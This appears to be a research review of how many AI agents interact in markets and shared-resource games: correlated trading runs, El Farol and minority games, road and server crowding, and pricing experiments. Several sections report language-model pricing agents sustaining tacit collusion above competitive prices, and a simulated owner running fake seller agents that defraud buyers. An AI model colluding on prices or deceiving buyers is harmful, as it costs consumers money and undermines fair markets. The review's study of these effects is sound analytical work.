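Suppose an agent that keeps its stocks gains 1 if the others keep theirs and loses 10 if they sell, while an agent that sells first loses 2. If p is the chance that the others sell, keeping the stocks yields 1 − 11p on average, which is better than selling only if p is below 3/11, or about 27%. An agent can therefore have good reason to sell even if it thinks the others will probably keep their stocks. If fast agents all decide to sell for this reason, a run that once took days or weeks could take minutes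 or hours, leaving less time for buyers or central banks to respond. AI would not necessarily make every shock worse, because agents that reason alike could also all keep their stocks and calm the market.

Kohli's model moves in steps of one day, so it can't test this. It can represent a week of forced selling, but not a run like the one in 2010.

### Why risk might stay high after the pressure to use AI eases

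*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) adds a slower effect: fund managers who rely on AI lose practice in judging investments themselves, which makes it harder to stop relying on it. In the paper's simulation, the variance of a manager's errors grows each period by 2% times the degree to which the manager relies on AI. For a manager who relies on AI for half of each judgment, the variance would double in about 70 periods.

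If managers adopted AI because they feared standing out from their rivals, they don't give it up as soon as that fear eases. Their own judgment is worse than before, so AI still looks like the better choice. They give it up only when the fear falls well below the level at which they adopted it, and they then make larger errors than they did before they used AI. The simulated market took about 8 years to move towards AI and more than 15 to move back.

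Their measure of risk is

r = (share of institutions using AI × similarity of their signals × feedback) / price impact,

and extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Feedback here means that a wrong price can change the true value, for instance when a company whose stock has fallen has to pay more to borrow. Using data from American funds, Meng and Chen estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, which makes extreme losses 1.18 to 1.54 times as large. They favour limits on how similar the models are. Reducing the similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08 in their calculations.

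Meng and Chen put price impact in the denominator, whereas in Kohli's formula a larger impact strengthens the loop. Their interpretation is also hard to follow. They define impact as the inverse of market depth, so when AI use lowers impact, the market should become deeper, but they say it becomes thinner. This casts doubt on their claim that risk grows faster and faster as AI spreads.

The argument about lost skill doesn't depend on that formula, but the evidence for lost skill is indirect. Meng and Chen show that the average similarity of large American funds' portfolios rose after 2016 from 0.089 to 0.100, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also find that the longer investment advisers have used AI, the more their filings refer to AI and the less they refer to human judgment. Neither finding measures whether managers have lost skill or how long retraining them would take.

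## What happens when agents compete for limited capacity?

When many agents want the same limited resource, such as a charging point, a server or a quiet road, each agent's best choice depends on how many others choose the same thing. Agents that forecast demand the same way tend to arrive together or stay away together. This leaves the resource underused at some times and overloaded at others, even if no service breaks down.

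### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) gives the standard example, the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They know only the attendance in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a small crowd and all stay home if they expect a large one.

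Arthur gave each simulated person a different, randomly chosen handful of simple forecasting rules, such as expecting the same attendance as last week or the average of the last four weeks. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it always averaged about 60. When too many people followed rules that predicted a crowd, few came. The rules that predicted low attendance then became more accurate, so people switched to them and came back. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically how this process relates to the game's equilibria, in which people decide partly at random.

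### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduces the problem to a choice between two sides. In each round, an odd number of players each choose a side, and those on the less crowded side win. Players remember which side won in each of the last M rounds, so there are 2^M possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every history. Each player has a few random tables and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

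The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of available information to the number of agents, 2^M/N. When the ratio is low, many agents respond to few histories, and large groups make the same choice. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* describes the resulting cycle. If the agents split fairly evenly after a certain history and side A wins, every table that lists A for that history gains a point. The next time the history occurs, a crowd chooses A, and the few agents on side B win. That result cancels the point, so the agents split fairly evenly the third time, and the cycle repeats.

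As the ratio rises, the swings shrink to a minimum below the level that random choice would produce. The review *Minority Games* (2008) puts the critical ratio at about 0.34 for large populations in which each player has two tables. At still higher ratios, players hardly coordinate, and the swings approach those of random choice. In simulations of 101 players, *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* found the smallest swings at a memory of six rounds, a ratio of about 0.6.

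Adding agents without lengthening their memory lowers the ratio, so a population that shares a resource well can start to crowd it as the population grows. To keep the ratio constant, agents must remember one more round each time the population doubles. The guide *The Minority Game* explains that new agents also exploit any pattern in the results and so remove it. Below the critical ratio, the history no longer helps agents predict the winning side, but the swings remain large.

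These predictions assume that players draw their tables at random. When Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best, they ended up with a population of copies and reported "tremendous waste". Agents that run on one language model may resemble those copies more than players with random tables, so designers can't use the critical ratio to decide how much history to show them.

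### Groups that move together

The size of the swings depends on how many agents act as a block. Suppose every agent requests the resource with probability p, agents in the same group always do the same thing, and the groups act independently. The variance of total demand is then

p(1 − p) × (sum of the squared group sizes).

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, applies this kind of calculation to seven agents. If they split into groups of 3, 3 and 1, the sum of squared group sizes is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven move together and 7 if they all act independently. Splitting a single group of seven this way therefore cuts the variance by more than half.

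But variance measures the size of the swings, not how often demand exceeds capacity. The table uses a capacity of 2 and p = 2/7, so that average demand equals capacity.

| Groups | Sum of squares | Rounds with overload | Average excess demand per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent agents | 7 | 32% | 0.46 |
| 3, 3 and 1 | 19 | 49% | 0.87 |
| All seven together | 49 | 29% | 1.43 |

When all seven agents move together, they overload the resource least often, but they exceed its capacity by five requests each time. Groups of 3, 3 and 1 overload it more often than either of the other arrangements because a single group of three is enough to exceed capacity.

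Groups may also respond to each other. If the two groups of three always make opposite choices, demand is 3 or 4 in every round, which always overloads a capacity of 2 but never a capacity of 4.

### Seven small language models

Johnson's agents used six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, with two agents using the same model. In each round, an agent's model read the recent demand figures as a series of digits and predicted the next one. Separate code used this prediction to calculate the probability that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent had a disposition, a number between 0 and 1 that determined whether it tended to follow the forecast or do the opposite. The final decision was made by a weighted coin flip.

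Johnson compared five levels of agent sophistication at capacities from 1 to 6. At level 1, agents decide by independent coin flips with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. At level 2, identical models learn by adjusting their dispositions. Johnson calculated the results for these two levels without running any models. The other three levels use different models, and Johnson ran each of these 20 times for 500 rounds. Agents learn at levels 4 and 5 but not at level 3, and at level 5 they also join groups of agents with similar dispositions.

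When capacity was below about half the population, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most, and levels 4 and 5 also did badly. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload at the highest capacities. Grouping reduced overload below that point and increased it above. Among 15 agents, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and increased it by 8.9 points at 67%. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps.

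The turning point at one half probably comes from the design of the experiment. The seven initial dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models make similar forecasts, each agent that follows them is balanced by one that does the opposite, and expected demand is 3.5 whatever the forecast. Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 indeed stayed around three to four even when capacity was higher. Plain coin flips with a fixed probability of one half also give an average demand of 3.5, and they produce the same crossover without any model, learning or groups:

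| Capacity | Overload, probability set to capacity ÷ 7 | Overload, probability fixed at ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The low overload in the last row also has a cost, because on average the agents request only 3.5 of the five available places.

Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software. That would match the level 1 result only if the software made independent random requests at the right rate. To set that rate, it would need to know the capacity and the number of cars.

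Some agents had high win rates even though most rounds were overloaded. At a capacity of 1, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds, while 91.5% of rounds were overloaded. An agent also wins by holding back during an overload, so one that never requested the resource would have won 91.5% of the time. The winning agents mostly won by correctly predicting overloads and holding back, and they rarely obtained the resource.

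Johnson defends the small models as typical of what a device can run without an internet connection, but they are very weak by current standards, and in this experiment they only continued a series of numbers. The group formation at level 5 was also part of the added code, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. Repeating the experiment with 11 and 15 agents gave a similar turning point, but those populations are still small.

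### Larger models at the bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), which appeared a month earlier, tested larger commercial models in a similar game. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents chose whether to go to a bar. They were given its capacity, the number of players and recent attendance. With four agents and two places, a group of larger models that included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by independent coin flips would do so in 31.25%.

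Mori and Johnson warn that personality prompts and other settings also varied between the runs, so the difference may not be due to model size. The personality prompts had a large effect. With three agents and one place, overload was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic.

The scoring also encourages overload. An agent loses a point if it holds back when there was room, so it has a reason to request more often than would be best for the group. Suppose four agents compete for two places, and each decides independently at random whether to request one. The only shared request probability that no agent has a reason to change is about 0.65, which leads to overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players who randomise this way, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

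Other set-ups gave milder results. The 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could talk to one another, and attendance varied around a level slightly above the limit, according to Mori and Johnson's summary. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents sharing network capacity tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds. Unlike a place at the bar, network capacity can be divided into unequal shares, so each agent can take a little less.

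### Fifty agents on two roads

The largest test of how language-model agents compete for limited capacity is probably the one in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each day. Nobody appears to have run such a test with hundreds of agents. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so an equal split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Agents always knew their own recent travel times.

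| Daily message to every agent | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the same road. When 47 agents used one road and 3 the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 by switching alone. Arthur's simulated people drop a rule once it performs worse than another, but these agents kept avoiding a nearly empty road for all 100 rounds of the test.

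Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the tip and others avoided it, while nearly all the agents avoided it. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. An owner who delegates the choice to a common model could therefore do worse than one who doesn't.

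The warning's effect varies between models. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning when it reasoned first. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

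### Prices, limited information and different inputs

One response to the El Farol problem is to let the bar set prices. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, propose a model in which the bar learns how customers behave and adjusts its discounts, while each customer sees only some of the others. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

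Staying at home in this model gives a customer 0 and is never penalised, which already removes one source of overload. Suppose four agents compete for two places, and an agent gains 1 by going when there is room and loses 1 by going when there isn't. In equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.5, and overload occurs 31% of the time, compared with 57% under Mori and Johnson's scoring. An entry fee of 0.5 reduces each agent's probability of going to 0.33 and overload to about 10%, but then an average of only 1.3 agents come for the two places. The bar in the model maximises its own profit, so it might not choose the fee that makes the best use of its space.

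This calculation again assumes that agents randomise independently. If they all respond to a price the same way, a low price attracts all four and a high price attracts none.

Another option is to limit what agents see of one another. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play an El Farol game and five others. Every agent received a summary of the last round, and some could also see particular agents' past choices. The group tended to do worse as agents saw more of these choices, though the decline was not steady, both in the El Farol game and in games where agents could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves.

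Agents can also be given different information to act on. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and one round in which to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, and all the agents saw a record showing that A had just recovered from a failure. Four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, so about six jobs were finished instead of the possible eight. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

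The researchers then added a number to each prompt without explaining what it was for.

| Jobs finished, on average | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups, GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost as many requests to A when the numbers were different (158 out of 216) as when they were the same (160). The improvement therefore came from spreading the requests within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna hardly responded to the numbers. Haiku did spread its requests when each agent had a rule for which server to use for which numbers, and the average rose to 7.46.

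Crowding onto one server wastes work only when that server runs out of room before the deadline. If n jobs remain, there are h rounds left, and the servers can process a and b jobs per round, sending everything to A loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero, and Ezaki and colleagues found exactly these losses for Haiku.

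## Do more competing sellers' agents bring prices down?

Adding sellers sometimes lowers prices, as expected, when the sellers are language-model agents, but not always. In one set of experiments, adding a third seller raised prices to the monopoly level. In another, four sellers kept most of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. The outcome depends heavily on which models the sellers use, what the agents can see and how their instructions are worded. Controlled pricing experiments appear to include at most about six sellers, so any claim about hundreds is an extrapolation.

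### Setting prices and setting quantities

Economists study such markets with two standard games. In one, the Bertrand game, each seller sets a price. If the products are identical, buyers all go to the cheapest seller. Two sellers that each pay €1 a unit therefore undercut each other until the price is about €1, and adding a third seller doesn't lower it further.

In a Cournot game, each seller decides how much to produce, and total output determines a single market price. Suppose the price in euros is 13 minus total output in thousands of units, and each unit costs €1 to make. A monopolist produces 6,000 units and charges €7. If N sellers each choose the most profitable output given what the others produce, each makes 12/(N + 1) thousand units, and the price is

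1 + 12/(N + 1).

That is €5 with two sellers, €3 with five and €1.57 with 20, so each new seller lowers the price a little.

Most experiments with pricing agents use a Bertrand game in which the products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a bit more keeps some of its customers. Researchers compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

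### Why repetition can keep prices high

A seller that undercuts its rivals today may face lower prices from them tomorrow. Suppose N sellers of identical products all charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit M equally. Each keeps its price high until someone undercuts, and then sells at cost for ever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value to a seller now of a euro that it will earn in the next round. Keeping the price high is then worth

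M/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / [N(1 − δ)].

A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost all of M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as good if M / [N(1 − δ)] is at least M, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between them, which economists call tacit collusion. Two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 to do this, five need 0.8 and 20 need 0.95.

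Larger groups therefore need more patience, but software that changes prices often can easily meet the condition. At an interest rate of 5% a year, sellers that change their prices once a year have a δ of about 0.952, which is high enough for 21 sellers to meet the condition. If they change prices every day, δ rises to about 0.99987, and about 7,500 sellers can meet it.

The sellers must also notice when someone undercuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for two sellers when a price cut goes unnoticed some of the time. For N sellers of identical products and a detection probability of ρ, the same reasoning gives

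δ ≥ (N − 1) / (N − 1 + ρ).

If sellers detect only one price cut in ten, two of them need a δ of 0.91 instead of 0.5.

High prices can last under these conditions, but so can competitive prices, because sellers that all charge the competitive price in every round have no reason to change. The theory does not predict which of the possible outcomes particular agents will reach, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*.

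### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two copies of a learning program set prices for slightly different products in a Bertrand game. The program, a Q-learner, learns by trial and error which price earns the most after each combination of recent prices. The two copies never communicated, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of Cournot markets, reports that automatic repricing was already widespread on Amazon by 2020.

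Other learning programs often do compete. Bichler and colleagues tested seven of them in all 28 possible pairings, with each pair selling identical products. After ten million rounds, the price was close to cost in 25 of the pairings.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices. According to the summary in Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, each of two agents saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. The agents were told to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, but within 300 rounds prices were well above the competitive level. The researchers also went back to earlier points in finished runs, added concerns about a price war to an agent's notes, and had it choose a price again. The agent then charged more, which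 suggests that concerns about retaliation helped keep prices high.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, using copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They told each agent to maximise its profit with a δ of 0.95, and ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They ended a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

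Both benchmarks change with the number of sellers. In this market a unit costs $1, and if all N sellers charge p, each sells to a share

s = e^(4(2 − p)) / [N e^(4(2 − p)) + 1]

of potential buyers. The competitive price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), and the monopoly price solves p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − Ns). The table gives these benchmarks next to the experimental results.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices aligned | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above competitive level |
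|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | never within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so they report increases of only 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. Measured against the benchmarks for the matching number of sellers, three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price, and five were still well above the competitive price. The figure for five sellers is also the average of the lowest price in each run's final round, so buyers who preferred another seller paid more.

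The number of rounds measures how long sellers took to agree on a price, whether high or low. Two agents told to care only about immediate profit also aligned, after 159 rounds, but at the competitive price. Some of the delay with more sellers may reflect a stricter test, since all ten pairs among five sellers must stay within 5% of each other, compared with one pair when there are two.

The five sellers probably failed to align because they had trouble finding a common price and interpreting one another's price changes. Keppo and colleagues report that the agents' written reasoning became more defensive as the number of sellers grew. Lack of patience can't explain the failure, because a δ of 0.95 is enough to sustain the monopoly price even among 20 sellers of identical products. Five sellers in this market need only about 0.62, because undercutting wins fewer customers than it would if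 the products were identical.

Other experiments don't show the same decline at four sellers. Bichler and colleagues ran one market with three copies of Gemini 3 Flash and another with four, all selling identical products. Each unit cost sellers 0.10, and buyers would pay up to 0.36. In the last 100 rounds, the price averaged 0.26 with three sellers and 0.36 with four. The difference could easily be chance because each market was run only once, but the result with four sellers shows that prices can reach the monopoly level even when the cheapest seller takes the whole market.

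### Four sellers on the same or different models

Lee also used four sellers, testing 11 combinations of models in 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and four of a DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost too many customers. All four models were their makers' cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

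Mixing the models did not reliably increase competition. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall, although the market with one seller on each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because the Gemini sellers opened with the highest price and the others followed. The Gemini sellers gained little from this, while the Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less and earned more. In any mixture, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

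Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between two sellers affect prices much more than others. Two patient agents charged 22% above the competitive price, and a large and a small version of the same model came within a percentage point of that. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. When one seller was a Q-learner, the markup was between 2% and 8%, and the two sellers' prices never aligned.

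### Unequal sellers that choose quantities

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) used GPT-4 agents in a Cournot game in which each firm chose its output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. With two equal firms, average prices in nine runs ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. With five firms that had initial market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, prices in three runs were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its competitive amount and earned over twice its competitive profit.

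The agents could apparently compete, since GPT-4 settled on the competitive output when its rival always chose that output or simply responded to the previous round. To lower prices, Deshpande and Jacobson therefore replaced the largest firms' agents with a program that calculates the most profitable output given what the others produced in the last round. The price came very close to the competitive level when the two largest firms, with 60% of the market, used this program.

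It's unclear whether this remedy would work if many sellers adopted it. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market, output settles within six rounds even if all five firms use the program. But output doesn't settle in the earlier example, where the price is 13 minus total output. Five sellers should each produce 2,000 units there. If they each start at 1,900, every seller's best response is 2,200, then 1,600, then 2,800. The error doubles each round because all five sellers correct for it at once, just as the drivers in the last section all changed roads at once.

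### What the agents see and what their instructions say

Much of the evidence for high prices comes from agents that see every rival's price in every round. Bichler and colleagues started with two such agents, which sold slightly different products at about the monopoly price, and then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Asking the agents for probabilities over possible prices instead of a single price had no such effect. When agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose new probabilities every 50 rounds, the excess fell to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

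However, hiding rivals' prices doesn't always keep prices low. In a mixed pair selling identical products, one agent could not see its rival's price but learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The price averaged 0.26, against a cost of 0.10. This result also comes from a single run.

Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to pursue long-run profit in two sets of instructions. In the first, they warned it against actions that "undermine profitability"; in the second, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both, but much more under the first. Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, then tried three ways of lowering prices, running each case seven times.

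| Change to the two-seller market | Average price, "profitability" wording | Average price, "sells more" wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Damages for overcharging deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller that charges random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With two sellers the competitive price is 1.47, so there was no overcharging to correct under the second wording. Deducting damages brought prices under the first wording close to the competitive level, even though the agents never learned how the deductions worked. The random seller had the largest effect. Its prices averaged about 1.47, and it lowered the competitive price for the two agents to about 1.38, but they charged less than that.

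Adding a third seller lowered prices in Garra's experiment and raised them in Keppo and colleagues'. The experiments also used different models and prompts, but one likely reason is that a seller that sets prices at random neither follows a rival's increase nor punishes a cut, so the other sellers can't win its cooperation by keeping their own prices high.

Telling agents not to collude has had inconsistent effects. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to pairs of GPT-5 mini agents, two patient agents charged 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee describes a study of two-firm Cournot markets by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

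High prices also don't prove that agents are colluding skilfully. Without the instruction, the two patient GPT-5 mini agents charged 2.31 on average, which is 57% more than the competitive price and far above the monopoly price of 1.93. At 2.31, the demand formula gives each agent a profit of 0.24 a round, barely more than the 0.22 it would earn at the competitive price and well below the 0.34 at the monopoly price.

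### Prices that fall too far

Competition between agents can also bankrupt the sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that bought stock at $1 a unit and sold it to 50 consumers over 365 days. Each consumer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of the firms went bankrupt after undercutting one another below cost, and the survivors then charged 3.4 times the unit cost. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. In both cases, buyers got very low prices for a while and then faced a near-monopoly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt, and the price was about 1.9 times the unit cost.

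Karten and colleagues told some or all of the firms never to sell below cost. With Gemini, the instruction prevented most bankruptcies only when all five firms had it. When consumers compared all five prices instead of three, more than 65% of firms failed even when all five had the instruction, whichever model they used.

The market's rules probably contributed to these failures. Each firm starts with $500, pays $2 a day in overheads and, according to the published formula, also loses 5% of its cash every day to a tax. A firm that sells exactly at cost would last 250 days without the tax but only about 51 days with it. The experiment shows that models differ greatly in how they price under this pressure, but its bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about ordinary shops. Each setting was also run only three times.

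Training some sellers' agents can help their untrained competitors survive. Karten and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the results of such markets. When the trained model ran some of the firms, 68% of the untrained competitors survived, compared with none before the training.

### Sellers that are not really separate

A second Agent Bazaar market had 12 sellers of used cars and 12 buyers. One dishonest owner controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When buyers' reviews had damaged a seller's reputation badly enough, the owner replaced that seller with one that had a new name and a fresh rating.

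With three fake sellers, their owner took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, the owner took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids than with three. With six, telling buyers to check each car's price and description against the seller's reputation cut the fraudulent share by roughly 30%.

In the market with nine fake sellers, there were only four independent owners. The owner of the fake sellers used them for fraud, but an owner could just as well use them to set prices jointly. Counting sellers can therefore greatly overstate the amount of competition.

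### Prices that hardly move

Both collusion and price wars require agents that keep changing their prices. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), the agents rarely changed theirs. The paper simulates a Nepalese tourist district with 100 agents and 762 businesses. Agents could work, shop and talk, and some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. The main comparison covered two simulated weeks, with nine runs per setting, all on one Qwen model.

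A twelvefold increase in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.62. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much on average. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could have been due to chance. Agents changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether tourists were few or many.

Regmi and colleagues do not interpret this as a decision to keep prices low. Setting a price was one of 19 possible actions, and agents chose it about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. Starting prices also stayed the same unless an owner changed them. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, the software prompts the agent for prices at regular intervals and gives it little else to do. Whether a shop's agent competes at all may therefore depend on whether someone has made pricing a regular part of its job.

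### What could change with hundreds of sellers?

Agents that reprice daily could meet the patience condition even with thousands of sellers, so that condition does not rule out high prices in a large market. A bigger obstacle to high prices is the difficulty of detecting a price cut when sellers see only their own results. Suppose every seller in the market that Keppo and colleagues used charges the monopoly price, and then one cuts its price by 5%. Each rival loses about 9% of its sales if there are four sellers, but only about 0.3% if there are 200, a loss that ordinary variation in demand would hide. Agents that can read all 200 prices would still notice the cut. Bichler and colleagues' results on hidden prices may therefore matter more in large markets, although they come from pairs of sellers.

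A larger market is also more likely to include a seller that won't keep its prices high. If each seller independently has a 5% chance of being one, a market of four has an 81% chance of containing none, while a market of 200 has a chance of about 1 in 28,000. But sellers that use the same model with similar instructions are not independent. If the model tends to keep prices high, all 200 might do so. Lee's results show how much this tendency varies between models.

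One such seller may not lower the price for everyone. In a Bertrand game with identical products, it can serve the whole market, but a real seller may have only enough stock for a few customers. The smallest of Deshpande and Jacobson's five firms produced more than its competitive amount, and the price still stayed high. Experiments with a few firms may be a better guide than you'd expect from the total number of sellers if three sellers make most of the sales and 200 others share the rest.

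Across several models, agents can keep prices high without communicating, to an extent that varies with the model and the information it receives. The more specific results are much less certain. Five sellers failed to align in a test of one DeepSeek model with one prompt. The effect of a random third seller was tested with one model in a two-seller market, and four sellers of identical products held a stable monopoly price in a single run. None of these results shows how many sellers are needed before prices can be expected to become competitive.

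## Which kinds of agent win out when users can switch?

Users who can switch tend to keep agents that serve them well and to copy other users' successful choices. A behaviour can therefore become common without any agent changing what it does. The behaviour that is best for each user individually may leave everyone worse off when it spreads. Evolutionary models track the share of the population that uses each strategy.

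### Growth by relative success

Let xᵢ be the share of agents that follow strategy i, fᵢ their average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

so a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. In a model that moves in steps, the equivalent is xᵢ(next) = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄.

Suppose agents meet in random groups of four. Each has 1 unit, which it can keep (selfish) or put into a common pot (cooperative). The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally among the four, so an agent that contributes gets only half of its own unit back. If 60% of agents cooperate, a cooperative agent earns 1.4 on average, a selfish one earns 1.9, and the population average is 1.6. The cooperative share falls to 0.6 × 1.4 / 1.6 = 52.5% in the next step. It keeps falling because a selfish agent earns 0.5 more whatever the others do. Average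 earnings fall with it towards 1, although everyone would earn 2 if all agents contributed.

### Copying and chance

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large. In a finite population, a common rule is that a user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's agent with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other user earns and β is how strongly users respond to the difference. If β is 0, copying is a coin toss. If β is very large, users always copy a more successful user and never a less successful one.

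Suppose one user adopts a new agent that always earns 0.1 more than the old kind, β is 1, and users make their comparisons one at a time. In a population of 10, the new agent has a 15% chance of eventually replacing the old kind, but an agent that earns 0.1 less would still have a 6% chance. Among 512 users, the worse agent's chance is practically zero, and the better one's is only 9.5%. Large populations reliably eliminate worse agents, but they also lose most improvements, because a new agent's first few users often switch away before it can spread.

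### Selfish strategies in large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied this copying rule to strategies written by language models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe cooperative (for example, "altruistic") or selfish strategies in words, then write them as code. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game. The code then played without further calls to the language models, which made large populations practical. Each strategy could use the number of other players who had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities.

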